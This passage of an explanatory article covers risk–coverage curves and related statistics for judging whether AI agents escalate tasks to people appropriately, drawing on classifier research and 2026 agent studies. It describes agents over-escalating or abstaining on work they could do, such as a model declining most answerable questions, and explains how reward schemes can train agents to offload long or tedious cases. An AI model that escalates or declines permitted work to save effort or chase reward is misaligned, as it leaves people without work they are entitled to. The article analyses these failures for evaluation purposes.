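# Risk–coverage curves for judging when AI escalations are warranted

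## What escalation, coverage and selective risk mean

A risk–coverage curve is a graph for judging systems that may decline part of their work. It plots a system's error rate on the cases it keeps, called selective risk, against the share of cases it keeps, called coverage. Engineers developed the idea for classifiers, programs that sort inputs such as images into categories and may refuse the doubtful ones. In 2026 several research groups applied it to AI agents, programs that use a language model to work through a task in steps, such as looking up records, running software or writing to customers. These agents can also escalate a task, which means passing it to a person. With some further measurements, the curve can show whether an agent escalates the tasks it would have failed.

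The escalation rate, the share of cases that an agent hands over, is the easiest figure to collect, but it is a cruder one. Salesforce's *Agentic Enterprise Index*, published on 7 August 2026, covers businesses that ran the software company's agents from February 2025 to April 2026. It reports that the rate at which customer-service agents passed chats to human staff was "holding steady at 32%" while the number of chats grew many times over. Salesforce presents the steady rate as a sign of deepening trust, and it may be, but the rate is equally consistent with good and bad agents. The agents may have passed on the third of chats that they would have handled badly, or they may have passed on the long and tedious ones and handled a fair number of the rest badly. The index gives no error rate for the chats that stayed with the agents. It claims that agents solved seven chats in ten without human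 help, which is so close to the 68% that were not escalated that it seems to count all of those chats as solved.

### The quantities

A *case* is a unit of work whose result somebody can mark as right or wrong, such as a chat, a loan application, or a question about a patient's record. An agent *escalates* when it hands a case, or a decision within it, to a human. *Coverage* is the fraction of cases that the agent handles without a human, so it equals one minus the escalation rate. *Selective risk* is the error rate on the cases the agent handles alone. *Full-coverage error* is the error rate the agent would have if it handled every case alone.

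In symbols, number the cases from 1 to $N$. Let $g_i = 1$ if the agent keeps case $i$ and $g_i = 0$ if it escalates. Let $\ell_i = 1$ if the agent's own attempt at the case fails, or would fail if it made one, and $\ell_i = 0$ otherwise. Then coverage $c$, selective risk $r$ and full-coverage error $r_1$ are

$$c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i g_i, \qquad r = \frac{\sum_i g_i\,\ell_i}{\sum_i g_i}, \qquad r_1 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \ell_i .$$

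The subscript in $r_1$ is a reminder that full-coverage error is just selective risk at a coverage of 1.

A selective risk means little without the coverage that goes with it, because selective risk is easy to lower by escalating more. An agent that escalates everything makes no errors, though strictly its selective risk is then zero divided by zero. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, remark that rejecting every input trivially achieves zero risk. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, point out that if every case goes to a person, the agent has saved nobody any work.

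There is a less obvious gap. Where $g_i = 0$, the case drops out of both the top and the bottom of the fraction for $r$, so nothing about the escalated cases enters selective risk. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, note the consequence for classifiers: the predictions on rejected inputs can be arbitrary, and the selective risk stays the same. Only full-coverage error brings those cases back in. If $q$ is the share of escalated cases on which the agent would have failed had it tried, the *escalated-set failure rate*, then

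$$r_1 = c\,r + (1-c)\,q .$$

Anyone who knows coverage, selective risk and full-coverage error can solve this for $q$. Coverage and selective risk alone leave $q$ open.

### Tracking failure and offloading work

In a hypothetical example, three agents each receive the same 1,000 insurance claims and escalate 300 of them. We assume for simplicity that a claim's length is unrelated to whether an agent gets it right.

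| Agent | Full-coverage error | Errors on the 700 claims it keeps | Selective risk | Escalated claims it would have got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-prone, escalates its likely failures | 20% | 21 | 3% | 179 of 300 |
| Error-prone, escalates long claims | 20% | 140 | 20% | 60 of 300 |
| Accurate, escalates long claims | 3% | 21 | 3% | 9 of 300 |

The escalation rate is 30% in every row. The error-prone agent that escalates long claims has a higher selective risk than the others because it lets 140 errors through. The other two agents have the same coverage and the same selective risk, but they escalate very different claims. The error-prone agent that escalates its likely failures sent the staff 179 claims that it would have settled wrongly, while the accurate agent sent them 291 claims that it would have settled correctly. A manager who saw only the claims that the agents kept could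 not tell which agent was tracking its own failures and which was offloading work.

Real records are less clear than this, because long cases are often the ones that agents fail on, but the problem is the same. An agent may hand over a case because it would probably fail, or because handing over is easier or better rewarded than trying. The evidence that would distinguish these reasons is in the cases that the agent never finished.

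Ordinary training can produce the second kind of behaviour. In reinforcement learning, developers score a model's attempts and adjust the model towards whatever scores well. Suppose that a correct result earns one point, a wrong one loses a point, and an escalation, as the safe outcome, earns half a point. An agent with a chance $p$ of success earns $2p - 1$ points on average by trying, which beats escalating only when $p$ is above 75%. Training therefore pushes the agent to hand over cases that it would get right seven times in ten. That may be sensible if errors are very harmful and reviewers have time to spare. But the score leaves out the reviewer's time, and if developers give escalation a full point, trying never earns more than escalating. If they also deduct points for long runs, the agent will tend to escalate long cases, whatever the chance of failure.

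### Escalating, abstaining and asking

Most of the older literature deals with *abstention*, in which the system declines and nobody answers. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) defines a classifier that outputs either a label or "don't know", which is abstention. Its motivating example, however, is a driving system that disengages and alerts the human driver to take over, which is escalation. The formulas for coverage and selective risk are the same for both, but the consequences are very different. An abstention leaves a case without an answer, whereas an escalation takes somebody's time and produces an answer that may be wrong.

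An agent's answer can also look like an abstention without being one. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a framework from the company Scale AI for deciding whether an agent is fit to deploy, uses clinical audit as an example. The agent reads a patient's record and answers a question such as whether the patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It can answer "yes", "no" or "indeterminate". "Indeterminate" means that there is too little data or that the medical facts are ambiguous, and this finding can be correct. Escalation is a separate step. The agent states its confidence, and a clinician reviews the case if that confidence is below a threshold. The agent therefore doesn't choose when to escalate, whereas in DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's experiments the model sees its own prediction and chooses whether to implement it or escalate.

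An agent can also escalate by asking a question in the middle of a task, then carrying on once a person answers. Chatrath and colleagues separate this from review at the end of a task because the two have to be evaluated differently. When the handover comes after the agent has finished, evaluators can save each run once and rescore it under any threshold. A mid-task question changes the rest of the run, so evaluators have to run or simulate the agent again for each policy.

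When an agent asks a human a question, the effect on coverage also depends on whether coverage is measured by case or by decision. One question removes the whole case from the first measure, because a human took part in it, but only one decision from the second. The choice of measure can also change selective risk. *REFLEX with Jev for Efficient Selective Control in LLM Agents* (2026) reports a test in which, at one threshold setting, the agent made 69% of decisions alone. One of those 251 decisions was invalid, a selective risk of 0.4%. The mistake was recoverable, and all 65 episodes that ran to the end without an escalation succeeded, so selective risk measured by the outcome of those episodes was zero.

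### From character readers to agents

In *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, Chow (1957) studied this trade-off in machines that read characters blurred by worn type and electrical noise. Chow looked for the system with the lowest error rate at a given rejection rate, and these two rates correspond to the axes of the risk–coverage curve. In 1970, Chow expressed the rule in terms of losses, so that the system rejects an input when the expected loss from answering exceeds the loss from rejecting.

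By the early 1990s engineers were plotting these curves for real systems. Geist and Wilkinson (1992), in *OCR Error Rate Versus Rejection Rate for Isolated Handprint Characters*, compared the digit readers that more than twenty-five organisations had entered in a test connected with the US census. Nearly all the readers were far better than chance at rejecting their errors, but far worse than a perfect sorter. One looked unusually efficient because its makers had submitted an illegal character, which guaranteed an error, for 90% of the images it rejected. This raised its error rate at full coverage and made its rejections look well aimed. Likewise, an agent that makes a poor attempt at whatever it escalates will appear to have escalated the right cases.

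El-Yaniv and Wiener named the risk–coverage trade-off and asked which combinations of risk and coverage a learner can guarantee. For linear classifiers, which separate categories with a straight boundary, they constructed a distribution of inputs on which any learner that guarantees zero errors must reject everything. Franc and colleagues later connected this work to Chow's. They showed that minimising total cost, maximising coverage under a limit on selective risk, and minimising selective risk under a floor on coverage all lead to the same strategy, differing only in the threshold. The strategy is to order the inputs by expected loss and reject those above the threshold.

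Geifman and El-Yaniv applied the method to deep neural networks, and one of their results illustrates the quantities. Their network for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, had a full-coverage error of about 6.5%. They set a target of at most 1% selective risk. On test images the network then kept 78.6% of the photographs and misclassified 0.92% of those. By the equation for $r_1$, the failure rate on the rejected photographs was roughly 27%. Rejection cut the error rate sevenfold, even though the network would have labelled almost three in four of the rejected photographs correctly. So a large share of escalations that turn out to have been unnecessary does not prove offloading.

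That calculation is possible because a classifier computes a label for every image, including those it rejects. An agent that escalates after reading the first line of a case leaves no answer to grade. This is the main difficulty in applying the method to agents, and work from 2026 deals with it in different ways. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) adopt the underlying idea in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They treat an agent's ability to recognise when it is likely to fail as one of four dimensions of reliability, and test whether its stated confidence separates its successes from its failures. They observe that accuracy cannot distinguish an agent that fails predictably on certain tasks from one that fails equally often but at random. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju have the model commit to a prediction before it chooses whether to escalate, which leaves an answer to check.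 They found that models escalate at very different rates even when their predictions are equally accurate, which is another reason to distrust an escalation rate on its own.

Chatrath and colleagues made the most direct transfer. They let each agent finish every case before any handover, which gave them full-coverage error as well as coverage and selective risk for 16 agent systems on 750 clinical-audit cases. Working alone, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Sonnet 5 had nearly the same accuracy, at 72.8% and 72.5%. For agent and reviewers together to qualify at 76% reliability, clinicians had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases and 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. Chatrath and colleagues explain that agents with similar accuracy can differ in this way because their confidence may be a better or worse guide to which cases need a person. For a hospital with 1,000 audits, GPT-5.4 would require 96 more reviews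 than Sonnet 5.

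## Building a risk–coverage curve from an agent's behaviour

An evaluator who wants to draw a risk–coverage curve needs two things for every case: an outcome, right or wrong, and an *escalation score*, a number that orders the cases from those the agent would keep first to those it would hand over first. Stated confidence is the usual choice, with the most confident cases at the front. For cases that the agent escalated, the outcome has to come from making the agent try them anyway or from some substitute. Here we take all outcomes as known. The procedure is then:

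1. Record a score and an outcome for each of the $N$ cases.
2. Sort the cases by score, with those the agent would keep first at the top.
3. Keep the top $k$ cases and count the failures among them.
4. Divide that count by $k$ to get selective risk, and divide $k$ by $N$ to get coverage.
5. Repeat for every $k$ from 1 to $N$, and plot the results.

If $\ell_{(j)}$ is 1 when the case at rank $j$ fails and 0 otherwise, selective risk at rank $k$ is

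$$r_{(k)} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \ell_{(j)} ,$$

which is the form that Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, use. Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, move a threshold instead and keep every case that scores at or above it. Both versions give the same points as long as no two cases share a score.

Suppose an agent attempts ten tasks and fails at the ones it ranked fifth, eighth and tenth by confidence.

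| Tasks kept | Outcome of the task just added | Failures so far | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | success | 0 | 10% | 0% |
| 2 | success | 0 | 20% | 0% |
| 3 | success | 0 | 30% | 0% |
| 4 | success | 0 | 40% | 0% |
| 5 | failure | 1 | 50% | 20% |
| 6 | success | 1 | 60% | 16.7% |
| 7 | success | 1 | 70% | 14.3% |
| 8 | failure | 2 | 80% | 25% |
| 9 | success | 2 | 90% | 22.2% |
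| 10 | failure | 3 | 100% | 30% |

The curve is jagged because each failure raises the risk and each later success lowers it. If the risk among $k$ cases is $r$, one more failure raises it by $(1-r)/(k+1)$ and one more success lowers it by $r/(k+1)$. These jumps shrink as $k$ grows, so with thousands of cases they are invisible over most of the curve. The left end, where $k$ is small, stays jagged however many cases there are, and a failure at rank 1 starts the curve at 100%.

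Even without the sawtooth pattern, the curve need not rise steadily. Abdaljalil and colleagues prove that risk falls as coverage shrinks if the confidence score ranks cases correctly, but real scores don't always do so. On medical exam questions, one of the models that Luo and colleagues trained reached a risk of about 15%, but its risk rose again as coverage fell further, so some of its most confident answers were among its less reliable ones. Chance may explain part of this, since at 1.7% coverage the model was answering only about 20 questions.

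Only the order of the scores affects the curve. When Luo and colleagues squeezed one model's stated confidences into 38% to 62%, its curve did not change. For the same reason, a well-calibrated model, whose answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, can still have a poor curve. On a set of multi-step factual questions, a model trained for calibration had a calibration error of 0.05 but got only 53.5% right among the tenth of its answers it was most confident in. A model trained to rank its answers had a larger calibration error, 0.24, but got 66% of its most confident tenth right.

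### One decision gives one point

An agent that outputs only "escalate" or "proceed" gives the evaluator no way to rank cases. Its behaviour has one coverage and one selective risk, so it gives a single point instead of a curve. If the evaluator also knows the error at full coverage, that adds a second point at the right-hand edge, but the agent's behaviour doesn't determine the points between them.

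Two systems are hard to compare when each has only a single point on the risk–coverage plot. In *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) imagine one model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% right. The second might also reach 99% on the 5% of questions it is most confident about, but the two points don't show whether it would. The researchers therefore compare systems at *matched coverage*. Where one system has an adjustable threshold, they set it so that both systems answer the same share of questions, then compare the error rates.

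### Where more points come from

The easiest way to get a full ranking is to ask the agent how likely it is to be right. The resulting curve measures how well the agent's stated confidence separates its successes from its failures. It also describes the actual escalations if an operator escalates every case below some stated confidence, as in the clinical audits of Chatrath and colleagues, but it may not if the agent decides for itself when to escalate. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, told small open models to answer a question only if their probability of being correct exceeded a given threshold. On average, the models answered only 6 percentage points more often when their stated confidence was above the threshold than when it was below, whereas full consistency would have produced a gap of 100 points. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports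 a similar inconsistency, and also that applying a cut-off to the stated confidence from outside could improve the models' scores.

An evaluator who wants to use the agent's own decisions can run each case many times and rank cases by the share of runs that end in an escalation. Language models normally choose their words partly at random, so an agent might escalate a borderline case in six runs out of twenty. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) treats abstention as a probability that depends on confidence and question difficulty, with an implicit threshold and a "policy temperature" that sets how gradually the probability changes around that threshold. If the change is abrupt, the agent escalates nearly every case in either none or all of the runs, which again leaves the evaluator with only two groups. An agent may also succeed in some attempts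 at a case and fail in others, so $\ell$ then becomes the share of attempts that fail. The curve measures whether the agent's inclination to escalate follows its failures. This makes it the most direct evidence about the agent's own escalations, but the repeated runs take a lot of compute.

An evaluator can measure escalation rates across groups of similar cases instead of across repeated runs. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told models how accurate a simple decision rule had been on cases like the current one, and measured how often the models escalated at each level of accuracy. Every model escalated less overall as accuracy rose, but several escalated more at one level than at a lower one. A curve that used those escalation rates as scores would put some groups in the wrong order.

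Evaluators can also vary the stated penalty for an error. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) describes prompts that offer one point for a correct answer and none for "I don't know", and that deduct, for example, 100 points for a wrong answer. Evaluators can plot each penalty as one point on the graph, using the model's own decisions about when to answer. A consistent agent that escalates a case at one penalty also escalates it at higher ones, so evaluators can score each case by the highest penalty at which the agent still handles it.

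Moon's models were not consistent in this way. When the prompt named "I abstain" as a permitted reply, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the abstention rate by less than one percentage point, whereas adding the line that named the reply raised abstention from 20% to 91% at a threshold of 75%. Without that line, no fixed set of beliefs could explain one model's decisions on 40% of the questions, such as declining at one threshold and answering at a higher one. Points collected from such a model bunch together, and the cases it treats as risky vary inconsistently between them. Larger models do respond more. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found that OpenAI's GPT-5-mini made the lower-cost choice 64.7% of the time by default, 75.8% once the prompt gave the cost of an error, and 87.1% when it also reasoned for longer. A curve made by varying the stakes therefore measures how well a model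 follows instructions as well as how well it knows the risk.

The remaining source is a failure predictor outside the agent. *PrefixGuard* (2026) learns from recorded runs to warn of failure during a new run. *CorrectGuard* (2026) estimates whether the decisions of a guardrail, a security filter around a language model, are correct. For one guardrail, it could leave about 36% of decisions unchallenged while keeping the error rate among them at 10%.

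Such a curve does not describe the agent's own escalations. Suppose we replaced an agent that escalates wisely with one that does the tasks equally well but escalates on the toss of a coin. The predictor's ranking and the outcomes would be the same, and so would the curve. What it does measure is how well the predictor would work if an operator used it to route cases, which gives a benchmark for the agent's own point at the same coverage. The predictor may also know little about the particular run. In *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026), a predictor that used only fixed features of each software task, before any run began, had an AUROC of 0.841, which is in the range reported for systems that watch the agent work. (AUROC is the chance that a score ranks a random success above a random failure, so guessing gives 0.5.)

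### Thresholds that operators impose and options that models learn

Confidence scores let the operator, rather than the model, decide how much to escalate. *GLiDE* (Allahyar, White and colleagues, 2026) presents a family of models that take a question and a list of possible answers and return a probability for each answer. The operator can escalate any question where the top probability is below a chosen cut-off. When one of these models answered every question, it was wrong 18.5% of the time. With a cut-off of 0.8, it answered 67.9% of the questions and was wrong on 5% of those. With a cut-off of 0.9, it answered 56% and was wrong on 2.6%. The operator can move along this risk–coverage curve by changing the cut-off, without retraining the model.

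GLiDE can also have "I don't know" among its possible answers. The developers trained it to choose that option on knowledge questions based on the starting model's confidence, so the model learned the boundary between answering and abstaining. Allahyar and colleagues note that an operator can use both methods, accepting each "I don't know" and then escalating any remaining low-confidence answers. The curve then stops short of full coverage, because no confidence cut-off recovers the cases where the model chose "I don't know". To extend the curve, the evaluator has to remove that option and take the model's best remaining answer.

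The difference affects who is responsible for an unnecessary escalation. With an imposed threshold, the operator chooses how many cases to hand over, and the model's confidence determines which ones. A model with a learned option to escalate determines both. If it escalates too much, the cause is its training or its instructions, and the operator may have no threshold to adjust.

A learned abstention option also needs careful counting. *Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering* (Chandrasekaran, 2026) describes a model that answers "yes", "no" or "TBD", where the training labels define TBD as too little evidence for either action. TBD can be the correct answer, like "indeterminate" in the clinical audits, but it also sends the case to review. If we count it as an answer, the model has 100% coverage on the 44,597 test items and an error rate of 17.4%. If we count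 it as a handover, the published error counts imply a coverage of 68% and a selective risk of 16%. Comparing that 16% with 17.4% understates the benefit of handing over a third of the items, because the 17.4% counts TBD as an answer. The matching baseline is the same model with only "yes" and "no" available, which would have been wrong on at least 36% of items because neither answer is right where the label is TBD.

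Training a model to abstain does not seem to make it much better at choosing which questions to leave unanswered. Zhang and colleagues compared TruthRL, a training method that gives one point for a correct answer, zero for an abstention and minus one for an error, with a simple confidence threshold applied to the starting model before that training. At matched coverage, 84.3% of the questions the trained models left unanswered were ones the starting model had got wrong. The threshold's figure was 84.6% when confidence was measured by how much several sampled answers differed in meaning, but only 59.5% with a cruder measure, the probability of the answer's words. The trained models still made fewer errors overall, but mainly because training had improved their answers.

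### Ties and unreadable replies

Agents often state the same confidence for many cases. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked Google's Gemini 3 Pro to estimate its chance of success before each of 100 software tasks. Its estimates averaged 99%, but it solved 22% of the tasks. Sorting by confidence cannot separate tied cases, so their order in the data file affects the curve. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) found this fault in existing software and corrected it by plotting one point for each distinct confidence level.

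Evaluators who want values in between can average over all orders of the tied cases. Suppose that $t$ cases with $a$ failures come before a tied group of $g$ cases with $b$ failures. *ShiftGuard* (2026) gives the expected risk after adding $j$ cases from the group as

$$\frac{a + j\,b/g}{t + j} .$$

In the ten-task example, let the tasks at ranks 5 to 8 share a stated confidence of 90%. Then $t=4$, $a=0$, $g=4$ and $b=2$, and the expected risk is 10% after five tasks, 16.7% after six, 21.4% after seven and 25% after eight. Without the averaging, the risk after six tasks could be anything from 0% to 33.3%, depending on the order of the tied tasks in the file. An operator using a confidence cut-off could get 40% or 80% coverage but nothing in between, unless a random draw settled which of the tied tasks to keep. The formula could also draw a curve for an agent that only says "escalate" or "proceed",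 by treating its decisions as two tied groups, but only the points at the agent's own coverage and at full coverage would be measured, and the rest would come from the averaging.

Some replies contain no usable score. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) counted 3 unreadable replies out of 300 as abstentions, while *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) assigned such replies a confidence of 50%. Under the first convention, an agent that garbles its output on hard tasks gets credit for escalating them. It can also be unclear whether an agent has declined. In Moon's experiments, classifying replies by content with a language model and searching them for abstention phrases gave different results for about 6% of replies.

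### Before, during or after the attempt

A score can be produced before the agent starts, during the run or after it ends, and the timing may change how tasks are ranked. Kaddour and colleagues had a fresh copy of each model estimate the chance of success at all three stages. Estimates made before the attempt tended to rank tasks slightly better than estimates made after seeing the finished code, though the differences were within the range of chance. The AUROC was 0.64 against 0.55 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.62 against 0.58 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Codex. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that plausible-looking code raised the reviewing copy's estimates.

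Other tests favour late scores. *Last Step Matters* (2026) found that agents' confidence at the last step was 15 points above their average over the first 70% of the run when they succeeded, and 6 points below it when they failed. *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026) found that all eight of its models judged their results more accurately after a task than before it, though they still overestimated how much they had completed. Whichever timing is better in general, the score should come from the point where the agent would actually hand over. A curve built from confidence after the attempt describes sending finished work to a reviewer, so it can't be used to judge an agent that escalates after reading the first line.

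For handovers in the middle of a task, a single cut-off may not suit every step. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) considers a junior agent that can pass its task to a more reliable senior one. At step $t$ of $T$, the junior has a belief $B_t$ that it will get the task right. Let $q$ be the senior's chance of being right, $\gamma$ the cost of escalating, $L$ the cost of an error and $\kappa$ the cost of each further step. Escalating costs $\gamma + (1-q)L$ on average, and carrying on to the end costs $(T-t)\kappa + (1-B_t)L$. Escalation is therefore cheaper when $B_t$ is below

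$$\tau_t = q - \frac{\gamma}{L} + \frac{(T-t)\,\kappa}{L} .$$

With $q = 0.95$, $\gamma = 1$, $L = 10$ and $\kappa = 0.05$, the threshold is 0.90 with ten steps to go and 0.85 at the end, so an agent with a belief of 0.87 should escalate at the start but not at the end.

To get a curve from complete runs of this kind, we can score each case by the lowest value that $B_t - \tau_t$ reaches during its run. If the operator raises or lowers all the thresholds by the same amount, the cases that cross their thresholds are exactly those with the lowest scores. This works only when the handover ends the agent's part in the task. If the agent instead asks a question midway and continues, each setting needs a new run.

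### Partial handovers and partial success

An agent may hand over only part of a case. Rayan and Tewari (2025), in *Learning to Partially Defer for Sequences*, distinguish two forms. In one, an expert supplies single steps and the model continues from them. In the other, the expert takes over at some point and does the rest. In their experiments on route planning and news summaries, both forms gave a better balance of cost and accuracy than handing over whole tasks. When the expert supplies single steps, they calculate a loss for each step and average it over the sequence. The loss is the model's error on steps it keeps and the expert's fee on steps the expert takes.

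When coverage is counted by step, an agent that does seven of ten steps and then hands over has 70% coverage on that case, not zero. Errors are harder to attribute. A person who takes over at step eight inherits any mistakes in the first seven, and an agent that receives an expert's answer at step two may succeed at step three because of it. Evaluators should therefore record who took each step and whether the whole case came out right.

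A single step may not be clearly right or wrong. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* points out that a long task usually has many valid routes, so several different actions can be correct at the same moment. It labels every step with the final outcome and asks the agent at each step for the probability that the whole task will succeed. This approach suits a curve counted by case but is less suitable for one counted by decision, because a single late mistake turns every earlier decision in the run into an error.

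The final outcome can be a matter of degree. *EmbodiedMonitor* records both whether the agent succeeded and how much of the task it completed, so an agent that meets nine requirements out of ten counts as a failure but has a completion score of 90%. The formula for the curve accepts either measure, since $\ell$ can be a fraction. If completion is used, selective risk is the average share of the work left undone. The right choice depends on how much the unfinished part matters. A report with one chart missing is still mostly useful, but a payment sent to the wrong account is a failure however many other steps were correct.

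## Finding out how the agent would have done on the cases it escalated

Every curve so far has needed an outcome for every case, but a deployed agent produces outcomes only for the cases it keeps. When it passes a refund request to a clerk, the record shows how the clerk settled the request but not whether the agent would have settled it correctly. An evaluator with this record can draw the curve no further than the agent's own coverage.

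The agent's record puts limits on its full-coverage error, the error rate it would have had if it had escalated nothing. Suppose an agent receives 200 cases, escalates 60 and makes 7 errors on the 140 it keeps, which gives a coverage of 70% and a selective risk of 5%. If it would have succeeded on all 60 escalated cases, its full-coverage error is 7 in 200, or 3.5%. If it would have failed on all of them, its full-coverage error is 67 in 200, or 33.5%. The record is consistent with both, so all 60 escalations could have been unnecessary even though the selective risk is low.

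*Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) discusses the general form of this difficulty, called the *selective labels problem*. The data available for judging a new way of making decisions were produced by the old one. For example, a court that keeps a defendant in jail never learns whether that person would have returned for trial if released.

A benchmark with known answers does not by itself show how the agent would have done on the cases it escalated. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tested eight models on multiple-choice questions about Arctic science, including some with no valid option. ChatGPT Astra had the highest accuracy, but it abstained on 63% of the questions that did have a valid option. The benchmark counts these as false abstentions, but with four options to choose from, the model might have answered most of them incorrectly.

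### Forced attempts and drafts

The most direct remedy is a *forced attempt*, in which the evaluator removes the option to escalate and has the agent try the escalated cases in a sandbox, a copy of its working environment where its actions have no outside effect. The share of these attempts that fail is an estimate of the escalated-set failure rate. The method assumes that the agent works the same way when forced to try a case as it would have if it had chosen to, and that the sandbox responds as the real environment would.

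*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) forced a model to attempt every task without changing the prompt, by blocking the words with which it began an abstention. The model had abstained much more often than its comparison models, and the test was meant to show whether it was abstaining on the right tasks. On a mixed set of tasks, it failed 86% of those it had previously declined and 58% of all tasks. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the figures were 99% and 85%. Almost none of the abstentions on programming problems were needless, but because the model failed 85% of all the problems, even random abstentions would mostly have fallen on problems it would fail. Reports should therefore give the failure rate on all tasks alongside the rate on declined tasks.

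An evaluator can also give the declined cases to a similar model that doesn't decline. *Honesty over Accuracy* did this with versions of one model trained with different penalties for wrong answers. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the version trained without a penalty solved 88.5% of all problems, but only 33.6% of those that the version with a one-point penalty had declined. The version with a ten-point penalty declined about a third of all problems, and the version without a penalty solved 75.2% of those. Declining them was still the better choice with one point for a right answer and minus ten for a wrong one, because answering would have lost about 1.7 points per problem. The method assumes that both versions have the same abilities, but the penalty may have changed those as well as their willingness to answer.

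Evaluators can save work by recording the agent's answer before it decides whether to escalate. The models tested by DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju predict before making that choice, so evaluators can check every prediction, such as whether a lender approved a loan, against the recorded human decision. An operator could do the same in deployment by storing the agent's proposed answer and comparing it with how the human resolved the case.

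This comparison assumes that the agent would have acted on its draft, that the human's resolution is correct, and that the human reached it independently. Human resolutions are sometimes wrong, and a clerk who reads the draft first may approve it out of habit, which makes the agent's failure rate on escalated cases look lower than it is. Drafts work better for short decisions such as loan approvals than for long tasks, where a plan written at the start is weak evidence of how the agent would have handled later steps.

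Once drafts exist, the evaluator can also estimate how handing cases to a human changed accuracy. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues, 2024) measures the effect of deferral as a medical researcher would measure the effect of a drug. For each deferred case, the effect is 1 if the human was right and the model wrong, −1 if the model was right and the human wrong, and 0 otherwise. The average over deferred cases equals the model's failure rate on them minus the human's.

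Palomba and colleagues prove that the usual measure, the accuracy of model and human together minus the accuracy of the model alone, equals this average multiplied by the share of cases deferred. A gain of 2 points from deferring a tenth of the cases therefore means that the human was right 20 points more often than the model on those cases. In their tests with a tenth of cases deferred, the average was about 27 points for labelling small photographs and 30 points for detecting hate speech. For classifying galaxies, where the model was better than the human annotators, it was not distinguishable from zero. The average can hide differences between groups. For chest X-rays, deferral improved accuracy by up to 26 points for male patients, but the gains for female patients were smaller and not statistically significant.

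### Auditing a random sample

Having the agent attempt every escalated case may take too much work, since each attempt needs a sandbox and a person to grade the result. The evaluator can instead have the agent attempt a random sample of the escalated cases and apply the failure rate to the rest.

Suppose that the evaluator draws 20 of the 60 escalated cases above and the agent fails on 6. The estimate of the escalated-set failure rate is 6/20, or 30%, with an exact 95% interval of roughly 12% to 54%. The full-coverage error is then

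$$0.7 \times 5\% + 0.3 \times 30\% = 12.5\%,$$

and if we treat the 5% as exact, the interval for it runs from about 7% to 20%. This is a large improvement on the original limits of 3.5% and 33.5%, but the audit still can't settle whether most of the escalations were needless.

The interval of 12% to 54% applies to the agent's escalations in general. For these 60 cases alone, the interval narrows to between 9 and 30 failures, or 15% to 50%, because the audit has already covered a third of them. Estimating a rate near 30% to within 10 percentage points would take about 80 audited cases, more than the agent escalated here, so a small operation would have to collect audits over several periods.

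The plain percentage is right only if every escalated case had the same chance of an audit. Auditors often prefer to look harder at expensive cases. Suppose that 10 of the 60 were high-value cases and the evaluator audited all of them, finding 5 failures. From the other 50 the evaluator drew 10 and found 1 failure. The total is again 6 failures in 20 audits, but each routine case in the audit stands for five, so the estimate is

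$$\frac{5 \times 1 + 1 \times 5}{60} \approx 17\% .$$

*Inverse-probability weighting* weights each audited case by one divided by its chance of selection. The method works only if the evaluator knows these chances and none of them is zero. If staff pick the cases that look interesting, nobody knows the chances, and weighting can't correct the estimate.

Medical researchers have long used the same correction, because doctors tend to give the definitive test only to selected patients. *Partial verification bias correction using scaled inverse probability resampling* (Arifin and Yusof, 2025) describes how this biases estimates of a diagnostic test's accuracy. A cervical cancer screening programme in Andhra Pradesh, described in *Effectiveness of VIA, Pap, and HPV DNA Testing*, randomly selected some women with negative results for a full examination. The researchers then weighted the women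 who had tissue results to represent all 2,331 participants. Of the 781 women who came for the examination, 670 accepted a biopsy and had results, and they were used to represent the others with the same pattern of screening results. Audits of agents also have missing results when a forced attempt crashes or runs out of time. Dropping those cases would bias the estimate if they are the hardest ones.

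When the audit finds few failures, a single one can change a weighted estimate substantially. In the example, the estimate was 17% with one routine failure, but it would have been 8% with none and 25% with two. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, found the same problem in a simulated screening study. When they varied the number of missed cases from 0 to 4, the corrected AUROC ranged from 0.550 (nearly useless) to 0.852 (good).

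### Inferring failures from the cases the agent kept

An outside evaluator may have no sandbox or drafts. Choe, Gangrade and Ramdas (2023), in *Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers*, imagine a customer who can try the free version of an image-labelling service, which abstains on some images, and wants to know how good the paid version, which never abstains, is. They define the *counterfactual score* as a classifier's expected score if it were not allowed to abstain. When the score is accuracy, the full-coverage error is one minus the counterfactual score.

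Choe and colleagues show that the observed cases determine this score under two conditions. Let $X$ be what the evaluator knows about a case, $g = 1$ if the system keeps it, and $\ell = 1$ if the system's attempt fails or would fail.

- *Missing at random*: among cases with the same $X$, whether the system keeps a case is unrelated to whether it would fail on it.
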